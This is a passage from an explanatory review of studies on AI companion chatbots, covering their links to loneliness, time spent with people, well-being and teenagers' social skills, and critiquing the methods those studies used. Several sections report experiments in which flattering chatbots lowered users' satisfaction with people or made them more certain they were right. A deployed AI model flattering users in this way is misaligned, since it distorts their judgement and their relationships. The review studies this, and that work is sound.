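A year later, 331 of the 439 people were still using chatbots. The odds of still using them were 1.95 times higher for each standard deviation of intensity in the first survey. If one person had a 75% chance of continuing, someone whose intensity was one standard deviation higher would have had a chance of about 85%. People who scored higher on intensity in the first survey also tended to score higher in the second (β = 0.42). The same was true of self-disclosure (β = 0.29) and companionship as people described it in their own words (β = 0.28).

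These figures count people who had stopped using a chatbot by follow-up as having zero use. When only those who continued are included, the figure for self-disclosure is 0.50 instead of 0.29, which suggests that people who keep using a chatbot are fairly consistent in how much they confide in it.

Intense use at the start also predicted more companionship and self-disclosure a year later, but self-disclosure at the start did not predict more intense use. Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described their relationship with the characters in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Both counts cover the same people, so the rise can't be explained by the departure of users who wanted only entertainment. These findings fit the account by Shi and colleagues, in which people gradually start confiding in a chatbot that they use often for other reasons.

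### Less time with people

The follow-up survey, unlike the first, asked how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week, with six possible answers from under ten minutes to more than three hours. People who used chatbots more intensely at follow-up reported spending less time with others (β = −0.17), as did those who used them more for companionship (β = −0.14) or disclosed more to them (β = −0.15).

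These links are modest. Being male was a somewhat stronger predictor of spending less time with people (β about −0.21), and all the factors in each model together accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in that time. Much of the rest evidently depends on other things, such as whether someone lives alone or works in an office.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the links as displacement. They may be right, but they asked about in-person time only once, in the same survey that measured current chatbot use. A man whose friends have all moved away would have little company and plenty of time for Character.AI, even if the app had not replaced any time with friends. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to know how much time users spent with people a year earlier.

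People were also talking less before today's companions existed. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed recordings from 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people wore devices that captured short stretches of sound during the day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year, a total decline of 28%, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages replaced many of the spoken words. Some Character.AI users may therefore have had quiet social lives long before they used the app. But the earlier decline isn't evidence against displacement, since chatbots could reduce conversation between people further.

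### How large is the effect on well-being?

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether chatbot use predicted well-being, which they measured with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. After adjusting for well-being at the start and chatbot use at follow-up, they found no significant direct link between use at the start and well-being a year later. The coefficients were −0.03 for both intensity and companionship, and −0.04 for self-disclosure. On these figures, someone who used Character.AI heavily and then stopped would not be noticeably worse off for it.

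The researchers did find indirect links. In one, people who used chatbots more intensely at follow-up spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. A mediation analysis multiplies the two coefficients:

indirect effect = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The first number links intensity to time with people, and the second links time with people to well-being. Someone who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people. Based on the published figures, this is around 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. The results for companionship and self-disclosure are almost the same.

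The effect is smaller still when traced from the beginning of the year. Only part of a person's initial intensity persisted, so the calculation needs a third coefficient:

0.42 × −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.01

A small average effect could include larger effects on some people. If a few users stopped seeing their friends and most saw theirs as often as before, the average change would still be close to zero.

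Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' coefficients suggest that lower in-person interaction explains less than a third of the total link between chatbot use and well-being in the full sample, although the researchers write that it "mainly explained" the link. The indirect effect through time with people was −0.02. After they accounted for that time, the remaining link between intensity of use and well-being was −0.06. This narrowly missed statistical significance, which doesn't show that it was zero. Among people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and significant.

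The rest could come from something chatbots do to users besides keeping them at home, or from unhappiness that leads people to use chatbots. The researchers did not model whether low well-being at the start predicted more use later, the direction Folk and Dunn found for loneliness. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing use at follow-up with weighted combinations of use at the two surveys, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. Recent use may matter more than past use, but the same pattern would appear if people turned to chatbots when they were feeling low.

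### Reddit before and after Replika

Survey participants may misremember how they felt. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided this problem by using what people had written at the time. They searched the main Replika forum on Reddit for phrases such as "my Replika" and identified 3,451 users. They then collected everything these users posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

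People who take up Replika differ from other Reddit users, so Yuan and colleagues looked for similar people in three comparison groups. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa. The third posted about films or cute animals but not about AI assistants. The researchers gave each person in this group an arbitrary starting date.

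To match the groups, the researchers estimated each person's propensity score, which is the probability that someone with that person's history would be a Replika user. They based it on how often people posted, how often they used the 500 most common words in the data, and how much of their writing had expressed loneliness, depression and other kinds of distress. They then sorted people into narrow bands by score and compared Replika users only with others in the same band. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

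The researchers then compared how much the groups changed:

estimated effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Subtracting the second change removes stable differences between the groups and the effects of anything that influenced both equally, such as a gloomy winter. The method assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so it fails if Replika users would have had a worse year anyway.

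The table shows how Replika users changed relative to each group.

| Comparison group | Posts expressing loneliness | Replies to others per own post | Posting frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot forums | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Voice-assistant forums | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Film and animal forums | Rose | No significant change | Fell |

The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by roughly half a percentage point relative to each of the three comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues also report relative differences of between 63% and 106%, which sound much more alarming. Posts expressing suicidal thoughts and depression also rose relative to all three groups.

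But average loneliness in Replika users' posts hardly changed. Most of the gap arose because loneliness fell in the comparison groups. Replika may have kept its users from recovering as others did. Or the matching may have paired Replika users who were always lonely with people having an unusually lonely year, who would tend to recover anyway. The matching also left differences of up to 0.23 standard deviations between the groups, which is within the conventional limit of 0.25 but larger than many effects in this field.

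The starting date is another problem, because people may first post about Replika long after they start talking to it. Someone who had used the app for two years before joining a forum would count as a new user. The researchers' search also began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. Some may have first posted in response to the removal, so their "after" year would have begun with losing a companion they already had.

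### What Reddit posts can reveal

A person's posts can show a change in what they write about without relying on anyone's memory, but they are a less direct measure of how the person feels. Yuan and colleagues used software that was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people and classified about 90% of test posts correctly. Software with that accuracy can still produce many false positives when few posts are about loneliness. If 20 posts in 1,000 are really lonely and the software is right 90% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 18 of the lonely posts and 98 of the others.

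Such mistakes matter less if they are equally common in every group before and after. But people who have just joined a Replika forum start writing about companionship, and a post about how Replika helped someone through a lonely period might be mistaken for one expressing loneliness. This change of topic may also help explain why Replika users began to use more words that the researchers' software classes as interpersonal, since a sentence like "She remembered my birthday" could be about a girlfriend or a chatbot.

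Reddit posts show even less about offline social life. Replying to fewer people online could mean that someone is withdrawing, or that they are out with friends. The behavioural results also depend on the comparison group, as Replika users posted more often relative to people interested in voice assistants but less often relative to the other two groups. Yuan and colleagues interpret a narrower range of topics as a sign that users reach out to people less. That seems doubtful, since someone can write about a single hobby and still have a busy social life.

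### Why people can come to seem like hard work

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used companion apps. They recruited participants mainly through forums and Facebook groups devoted to those apps, so the interviews can show how a companion might affect someone but not how often it does.

One young woman, who was married or had a partner, said she no longer saw much need for friends because Replika was enough. She had tried to put people first, but it never really worked, and she ended up in bed chatting to the app. She also complained that Replika did not understand her as a real person would, so she still saw what people could offer. She seems to have stayed home because going out took effort and the chatbot was already there.

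Yuan and colleagues think that an always-available companion makes human relationships feel more demanding by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found a slight effect of this kind after a single flattering conversation. Over months, even a small reluctance might matter if it keeps someone from calling a friend when they're tired. The interviews can't show whether Replika caused the reluctance, because an interviewee may have found company tiring before she downloaded it.

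She also credited Replika with improving her judgement. When she told it about some bad decisions, it advised her to stop rushing, and she said she had changed for the better. Aristotle would count thinking before acting as part of practical wisdom. If her account is right, the same companion helped her make better decisions and made it easier for her to avoid people, and a single score for benefit or harm would not show both effects.

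Other people's reactions can make the social effects worse. One man's family and friends complained that he spent too much time with chatbots, and another user said most people responded badly when she tried to introduce them to the apps. Someone who expects such a response may stop talking about a large part of their day, which leaves them with less to say to friends.

Some users found people easier to approach with an AI companion's help. A widower in his late thirties or forties, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, practised what he wanted to say to her with the fictional character most like her. He found that this helped him order his thoughts. Another man said he and his Replika worked as a team in online arguments, supplying each other with facts and points. This gave him more contact with people, but perhaps not much practice at listening to them.

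An experiment by Dunn and colleagues supports the widower's approach. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then either used AI to prepare for it or used AI for something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's supportive manner did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the one with the AI. Preparing with a friend or a notepad might have helped as much, but the experiment recorded whether people had the conversation, which is better evidence of social behaviour than whether they intended to.

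### Less company, or company that satisfies less?

The three long studies mostly agree that people who use chatbots more, or who use companions rather than other technology, tend to be somewhat lonelier or less happy later than comparable people. None found that social use made people less lonely on average over a year. The studies agree less about the cause. Folk and Dunn found that loneliness also leads to chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this effect, and Yuan and colleagues tried to remove it by matching.

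There is much less evidence on social behaviour. Folk and Dunn measured feelings, and Yuan and colleagues could observe only activity on Reddit, with mixed results. The long-term evidence that companions displace time with people therefore comes mainly from one question that Zhang and colleagues asked once. Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial provides stronger evidence of displacement because they chose at random who gave up AI. However, their participants used AI mostly for work. None of the long studies measured whether users became less patient, honest or considerate with the people they still saw.

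Less time with people also may not be the main reason that users feel lonelier. In the study of Character.AI, time with people explained less than a third of the link between intensity of use and well-being. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot lowered users' social satisfaction compared with a neutral one, but did not reduce their time with others. Perhaps some companion users see their friends as often as before but find it less satisfying.

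A panel study could distinguish these explanations by asking about both loneliness and time spent with people in every survey. If companions take the place of people, users should start spending less time with others before they become lonelier. If companions instead lead users to expect more from people, users could become lonelier while seeing their friends just as often.

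## Surveys, chat records and users' own accounts

One-time surveys can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but they include people the trials mostly missed, such as teenagers. Some also include records of what users typed. The surveys also let users explain in their own words what a companion has done for them.

### Well-being on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of those surveyed, 237 accepted an extra $20 to share chats containing 464,687 messages. The laboratory that ran the survey also ran the year-long follow-up of the app's users.

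Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of participants, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The survey question probably misses some companionship users, because someone who came mostly for fun could not also choose companionship. The software may also have overcounted. It labelled 80.3% of the chats as seeking emotional support, but one of its examples is a user who wants the strength to "carry on their legacy" in "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a character in a fantasy story than a user seeking support for themselves.

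Among people who used the app equally intensely, those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being. This figure is labelled as standardised, but it seems to be in points on the seven-point scale. The difference is about as large as the one between single participants and those with partners. Well-being was also lower among people who described the chatbot as a friend or partner, and among those whose chats contained more companionship.

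According to the article, the gap was wider among intense users. This sounds as if heavy use made companionship users unhappier, but the published coefficients suggest something else. Among people with other main reasons, more intense use went with higher well-being (0.30). For companionship users, a further term of −0.31 cancels that out:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users who spent a lot of time on the app were therefore about as happy as those who spent little. The gap between companionship users and other users widened because heavy users who came for entertainment, information or curiosity were happier than light users who came for the same reasons. The intensity scale may have contributed to this result, since it includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots.

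Companionship users who were more willing to share personal things with the chatbot had lower well-being, although confiding in people usually goes with higher well-being. Confiding in a chatbot might be less rewarding because it has no troubles of its own to share in return, or the people with the most to confide may have been the most distressed. Among the most revealing conversations, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. The results for intensity and confiding both come from the 130 or so people who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. Neither result was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship users by how people described the relationship.

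Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports that people with small social networks fared worse when they sought emotional support from chatbots, but the study it describes did not find that companionship was worse for them. Companionship was associated with lower well-being to much the same extent whether people had many confidants or few, and a further test ruled out all but a small difference. People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to seek companionship and more willing to disclose things.

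More intense use of any kind, by contrast, went with higher well-being most strongly among people with few confidants. The association was 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average number of confidants and 0.14 for people one standard deviation above it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but it could also mean that use helps people with few confidants more. The survey did not measure how participants treated the people in their lives.

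### A small group of ChatGPT users

Emotional conversation is much rarer on a general assistant. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to search more than three million conversations for signs such as affectionate language, pet names and requests for support. No person read the chats. The researchers concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, especially those who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of its voice mode on at least one day.

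Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of their conversations for a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that an average across the platform could hide an effect on such a small group. If companionship made one user in 20 less sociable by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, average sociability would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, too little for any of the trials to detect.

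The researchers also compared people's survey answers with their chats. Around 400 people had both answered a survey and had enough conversations in English for the comparison. Those who strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend used affectionate language in 26.6% of their conversations, compared with 15.0% among those who strongly disagreed. The answers and the chats match only loosely. Either some people are fonder of ChatGPT than they admit, or the software misclassifies ordinary warmth as affection.

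Over the weeks that the researchers followed the heavy users, these signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but they increased in a few people. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from using ChatGPT or from an event in those people's lives, such as a divorce.

### What users bring to a new chatbot

The effects of AI companionship may depend partly on the user. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion. They then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot not designed as a companion. Participants at first rated Study Bot quite differently from their own companion, but the two sets of ratings began to converge from the third week. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of Study Bot.

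If so, a long-standing user may need only a few conversations to start treating a new chatbot like the old one. But some people rate everything generously, which could explain why ratings of the two chatbots were correlated. Everyone in the study already had a companion, so it can't show how a first bond forms.

Hwang and colleagues also found that users who were strongly affected by a companion, such as those who felt attached to it or missed it when it was unavailable, tended to see it as able to think, plan and act. They also felt that it was aware of them, much as a television viewer can feel that a presenter is speaking to them personally, and they took an active part in the conversation. Looking human was only part of what went with these effects, so making companions less humanlike might not prevent strong attachments if they remained capable and responsive. The study measured how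 people felt about chatbots, but not whether they showed the same habits with friends.

### Teenagers

Many hopes and fears about companions concern people who are still learning to get on with others. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. They put some questions only to those who had used a companion.

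| What teenagers reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI companion | 72% | Everyone |
| Use one at least a few times a month | 52% | Everyone |
| Use one to practise conversation or social skills | 18% | Everyone |
| Find talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends | 31% | Everyone |
| Have used a skill practised with AI in real life | 39% | Users |
| Have discussed something serious with AI instead of a person | 33% | Users |
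| Spend more time with friends than with AI | 80% | Users |

The first figure may be too high. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" and included ChatGPT only when someone used it that way, but Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might still have had ordinary chatbots in mind.

The result most favourable to companions is that 39% of users said they had applied a practised skill in real life. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% against 34%). The most common skill was starting a conversation (18%), and 11% said they had used what they practised to apologise or settle a conflict. If they apologised well, companions were giving some teenagers practice in one of the skills that critics expect them to lose. De Freitas cites the survey's figures on social practice to support the idea that a companion can be a secure base.

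However, the question had no option for teenagers who had practised a skill with AI but not used it in real life, such as someone who rehearsed an apology and then lost their nerve. Respondents could only tick the skills they had used in real life or say that they didn't use AI to practise social skills, which was the answer 60% gave. The 39% is also hard to reconcile with the 18% of all teenagers, or about a quarter of users, who said they used companions for practice. Perhaps some teenagers who had never set out to practise anything ticked a skill because they recognised it.

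Only 10% of all teenagers preferred AI to friends, since two-thirds of the 31% who found AI at least as satisfying rated the two about equally. Everyone answered this question, so some teenagers were presumably comparing their friends with something they had never tried. Among users, 6% spent more time with AI companions than with friends. When the survey came out, Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, spoke in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", but the survey supports this only for a small minority.

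A third of users had taken something serious to AI instead of a person. This is a better reason for concern, although half of them had done it only once or twice. Some might otherwise have talked to nobody, such as a boy who asks a chatbot about his parents' divorce.

A newer survey suggests that children who find it hard to make friends are more likely to practise social skills with AI and discuss their feelings with it. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It covered AI of every kind, so its figures don't show a trend from the year before. Among those who used AI, 40% had practised conversations or social skills with it and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems. Of the children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 47% had practised and 48% had discussed their feelings, compared with 37% and 31%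 of those who didn't find it hard at all.

These children could be getting the help they need or settling for a machine. Most children said they would still talk to a person first about their feelings, with 56% choosing a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower, 16% chose the chatbot. A quarter of children who had discussed their feelings with AI said that it sometimes understood them better than most people did. A child who believes this may stop confiding in people.

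### Better with people, or further from them

Users report both gains and losses. In an earlier survey, Guingrich and Graziano compared people who regularly used a companion chatbot with people who didn't. The users said the relationship had been good for their social lives, while the non-users thought such a relationship would be harmful. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) also mentions research in which some Replika users reported better relationships with people. Users have first-hand experience of these relationships, but people whose companion made them miserable may have deleted it, and a survey of current users would miss them.

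Zhang and colleagues asked participants how chatbots had changed their lives for better and for worse, and published some of the answers. One person wrote, "Its made me better at social interaction in awkward situations." Another, who used a chatbot to cope with depression and loneliness, said they had practised communicating better. A third, who had trouble making friends and keeping a conversation going, said the chatbot's quick replies made them eager to answer. That person seems to have enjoyed the practice, but didn't mention finding it easier to interact with people.

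Others had withdrawn. One wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore," and reported becoming lazy about thinking because of chatbots. Another had stopped making friends and become very lonely. One user's partner was jealous of their flirting with chatbots. The couple argued about it, but the user didn't care and carried on. This indifference to a partner's distress is closer to a failure of mutual regard than anything the trials measured, though it may well have existed before the user turned to chatbots.

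Some answers may not describe the participants' own experience. The survey asked about "your life", but one reply begins, "Enhance Productivity: Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", and another explains what mental health chatbots provide. These read as if a chatbot wrote them. A tidy reply about developing "communication, empathy, and conflict resolution" may also have come from a chatbot, so it is weaker evidence for the hopeful view than a clumsier answer would be.

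The reasons users give are the most useful part of their accounts, because they suggest causes that researchers hadn't thought to measure. One participant sometimes preferred a chatbot because it wouldn't judge or "ghost" them (break off contact without a word). That person may be avoiding being hurt in these ways, and a friend who reliably answered messages might help them more than a less flattering chatbot would.

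Two others liked being able to vent or hear different opinions without "bothering" anyone. They were trying to be considerate, though critics tend to describe displacement as self-indulgence. They may have misjudged what their friends wanted, since many people like being asked for help. A researcher who recorded only the number of calls to friends would see the same drop whether a user was avoiding people or trying to protect them.

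### Judging one's own character

People can usually report what they did. The participant who no longer talks to a husband is probably right about that, and a teenager knows whether she apologised to her sister. People are less reliable about what caused their behaviour, because they can't know how they would have behaved without a chatbot. In the Replika trial, even some people who had only played word games reported effects on their social lives.

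People find it even harder to judge their own character. A man who has become less patient usually thinks his friends are slow to get to the point, not that he has changed. If he rates his patience every year, he may give the same answer each time because his idea of a reasonable wait has shrunk too. This is to be expected on Aristotle's account, since virtue includes judging situations well, and someone who is losing that judgement is less able to notice the loss.

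A flattering companion could make users' own accounts even less reliable. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to one became more certain that they were in the right, so they would be unreliable judges of whether it had made them less honest with themselves. Feeling better is an equally unreliable guide to a companion's effects. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the study of Replika users on Reddit, warns in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* against assuming that what feels good now will help in the long run.

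Users can also mistake a benefit for harm. One Character.AI user worried that chatbots had "skewed" their view of relationships, because chatbots respect boundaries while "real people cross boundaries and disrespect you". The user could have become intolerant of ordinary friction, or could equally have friends who treat them badly and have only now realised that they needn't put up with it. A friend who knew the people involved might see the change as progress.

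## Why the evidence is hard to gather and combine

Trials and long-term studies depend less than surveys on how well people judge themselves, but the same few weaknesses recur in them.

### Who ends up in a study

Lonely people are more likely to choose AI companions, so users differ from non-users before the first conversation. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* measured Character.AI users' number of confidants, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, but together these explained only about 3% of the variation in who came mainly for companionship. The other reasons, which might include bereavement or shyness, could also affect how users get on with other people.

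Trials avoid this problem by assigning the chatbot, but then they mostly study people who never wanted a companion. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3 minutes. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI users' average answer at the start was close to the option for 31 to 60 minutes a day. Results from paid novices may therefore not apply to people who choose to use companions.

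Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues chose how much to use the chatbot, from one minute to nearly 28 minutes a day, so the link the trial found between heavy use and loneliness is only correlational.

Adjusting for use can introduce bias. People with the engaging voice talked to the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4, so the voice seems to have increased use. The March 2025 version of the article compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot and found those with a voice slightly less lonely, though the latest version no longer reports these voice effects. But six minutes a day is ordinary for someone with the engaging voice and more than usual for someone typing. The comparison therefore matches ordinary voice users with keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

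### Expectations and missing comparisons

Participants' expectations can affect the results of these studies because people know whether they have an AI companion or have given one up. Drug trials can hide who is getting the treatment by giving the comparison group a sugar pill. The one-day comparison group that Zhao and colleagues used could reduce this problem but not remove it.

Trials that compare two chatbots can keep expectations more equal between groups. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a participant could tell that their chatbot was friendly without knowing that other people had a cold one.

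Such trials, though, have no comparison group that goes without a chatbot. In the March 2025 results from Fang and colleagues, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Without such a group, the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the change of season had caused both changes.

De Freitas makes the same criticism of Folk and Dunn's year-long panel. This seems a little harsh, because at least 70% of respondents in each survey had not recently used a chatbot socially. The panel therefore did include people without a companion, though nobody had assigned them to go without one.

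The groups in a trial can also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. De Freitas points out that it is unclear whether the chatbot in Li's trial with students remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, students in one group were getting to know a person while students in the other started afresh with the chatbot every day.

### When most of the sample disappears

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them, or 37%, a year later. They had recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the 480 or so they could still contact, roughly nine in ten answered. This is reassuring, because people leave a survey website for many reasons unrelated to chatbots.

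The people who returned differed from the original sample. With the other measured factors equal, the odds of returning were about 27% lower for someone one standard deviation happier than average at the start, and about 37% lower for someone who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely than average. Single people made up 41% of the original sample and 52% of those who returned.

Such differences can make published averages misleading. Across the six well-being questions, the averages fall from about 4.8 out of 7 to about 4.4 over the year, but the first covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. The drop therefore doesn't show that users became less happy. Zhang and colleagues' main analyses avoid this problem because they take account of each returning person's earlier score.

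Drop-out is harder to deal with when it depends on what happened to people between the surveys. Suppose 600 heavy users and 600 light users answer a first survey, and a year later 447 of them (again 37%) answer a second. The researchers want to know how many people have started seeing their friends less. The table gives two invented cases.

| Case | Group | Everyone who now sees friends less | Returned: see friends less | Returned: don't | Share seeing friends less among those who returned |
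|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | Heavy users | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 | 75 | 67% |
| No real difference | Light users | 300 of 600 (50%) | 111 | 111 | 50% |
| Real difference | Heavy users | 360 of 600 (60%) | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| Real difference | Light users | 240 of 600 (40%) | 89 | 133 | 40% |

In the first case, heavy users who have withdrawn from their friends have more free time and are more likely to answer the survey. Heavy use therefore appears to go with withdrawal, even though withdrawal is equally common in both groups. In the second case, heavy users who have withdrawn have lost interest in most things and are less likely to answer, so a real difference of 20 percentage points disappears from the results.

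Zhang and colleagues used a correction named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated from the original survey how likely each person was to return. From this they calculated a correction term, which is largest for people who seemed least likely to return, and added it to their equations:

outcome = effects of the measured factors + c × correction term

Someone who looked unlikely to return, but did, probably had some unmeasured reason for returning. The coefficient c estimates how strongly these reasons are related to the outcome, such as time spent with other people.

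This correction works only under certain assumptions. The unmeasured influences have to follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. They also have to affect everyone in the same way, but in the invented cases withdrawal affected whether heavy users returned but not whether light users did. The correction is reliable only if some factor affects whether people return but does not otherwise affect the outcome.

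In this study, the number of tasks a person had already completed successfully on Prolific is the best candidate for a variable that predicts whether they return but doesn't affect the outcomes being measured. People with one standard deviation more completed tasks had roughly twice the odds of returning. But someone who spends hours a week filling in surveys at home may see fewer people as a result, which would break the assumption. In the equation for time with other people, the correction term had a coefficient of 0.18, about as large as the link with intensity of chatbot use (−0.17). Either drop-out had skewed the results and the correction helped, or frequent survey-takers see less of other people, and the study gives no way to tell which.

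Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that people who left their trial would have answered much like people who stayed and had given similar answers earlier. This assumption fails if, for example, someone stopped answering because of a quarrel that week.

### Measuring the chatbot and the company together

Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only once, in the same survey as current chatbot use and later well-being. An invented example shows why a mediation analysis of such data can't establish whether chatbot use reduces time with other people or having less of that time increases chatbot use. The example assumes that the three variables are connected only by the following links, given in standard deviations.

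| What is really happening | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Chatbot use reduces time with people (−0.2) | Time with people raises well-being (0.3) |
| The reverse | Time with people reduces chatbot use (−0.2) | Time with people raises well-being (0.3) |
| Low mood | Well-being increases time with people (0.3) | Time with people reduces chatbot use (−0.2) |

In all three cases, chatbot use has a correlation of −0.2 with time with people, and time with people has a correlation of 0.3 with well-being. The correlation between chatbot use and well-being is also the same each time:

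−0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06

A researcher who assumes that chatbot use displaces time with friends will report an indirect effect of −0.06 whichever case is true. But in the second and third cases, taking the chatbot away would not change how often people saw their friends or how happy they were.

Zhang and colleagues were partly protected against this because they also knew people's chatbot use and happiness a year earlier. But they had no earlier measure of time with people, so they couldn't see who had started spending less time with others, or when. Their test with weighted combinations of chatbot use doesn't help, because it didn't change how the analysis treated time with people.

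Three of the six questions in their measure of well-being concern loneliness, belonging and support from others. Some of the link between time with people and well-being may therefore arise mainly because both measures describe the same social life.

Zhao and colleagues handled timing better by measuring socialising one week into their trial and loneliness at the end. The final loneliness can't have caused the earlier socialising, but something else, such as a friend's visit, could still have affected both.

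### Why character is barely measured

Researchers who came close to measuring character used substitutes, such as people's intentions to make amends or their ratings of their own humility. Nobody tested honesty by giving participants a chance to lie to a friend, or patience by keeping them waiting.

According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions*, research on companions has relied mostly on what people say about themselves in surveys and interviews. One reason is convenience, since a questionnaire about loneliness takes a minute and psychologists have tested the questions for decades. Habits of character form over years, but a survey of long-term studies by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter, announced in RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026), notes that most research captures only a single moment.

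Better measures exist for some virtues. In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and receive as many dollars as they report having rolled. Honest reports should average about 3.5. If companion users averaged 4.2 and a randomly assigned comparison group averaged 3.7, a larger share of the users probably lied, but researchers couldn't tell which ones. The test is also very different from Ruth's text to Tom, because it involves a few dollars and a researcher rather than a friend's trust.

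Hiniker and colleagues unintentionally came close to a behavioural test of patience. A researcher spoke very slowly to children to see whether they would repeat a made-up word, and most of them waited politely. In a similar test for adults, a stranger could take ten minutes to explain a two-minute task while observers count the interruptions. Even this would record only behaviour, not whether the listener was silently angry.

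Friends could supply some of what observers miss. A participant might call herself honest, for example, when a friend knows of a time she wasn't. Researchers could ask several of a participant's friends the same questions before and after a trial, without telling them which group the participant was in. But the friends might guess the group, and one who resents the chatbot may judge its user harshly. The loneliest users may also have no friends to nominate.

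### Doubts about stable traits

Researchers can learn little about a person's honesty from a single test, however well they design it. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated on a school test often didn't cheat at a game, and the correlations between different kinds of honesty test were typically only about 0.2.

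Averaging over many situations helps. If results from any two situations have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over n situations is:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, a test in one situation has a reliability of 0.2 and a test across ten has a reliability of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect measure. The less reliable the measure, the more people a trial needs. Suppose a companion lowers honesty by 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with one test of honesty would on average show a difference of only 0.09, and would need about 2,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten tests, the expected difference would be 0.17 and about 550 people per group would be enough. None of the weeks-long trials in this field had 2,000 people per group, so finding no effect on a single test of honesty would have been only weak evidence that there was none.

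Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Doris, go further and argue that experiments of this kind give us reason to doubt that most people have broad traits such as honesty. People may instead have narrower habits, such as being honest about money or with their children. Defenders of virtue ethics reply that Aristotle never expected full virtue to be common, and that people's average behaviour over many situations is fairly stable.

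If Harman and Doris are right, Ruth has no general trait of honesty for a companion to damage. The companion could still make her quicker to send a false excuse by text, while she remained as truthful as ever at work. A study that tested her only at work would miss the damage, and one that tested only her texts would exaggerate it. Researchers therefore need to sample different situations, some that resemble chatting with a companion and some that don't.

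### Studies that don't add up

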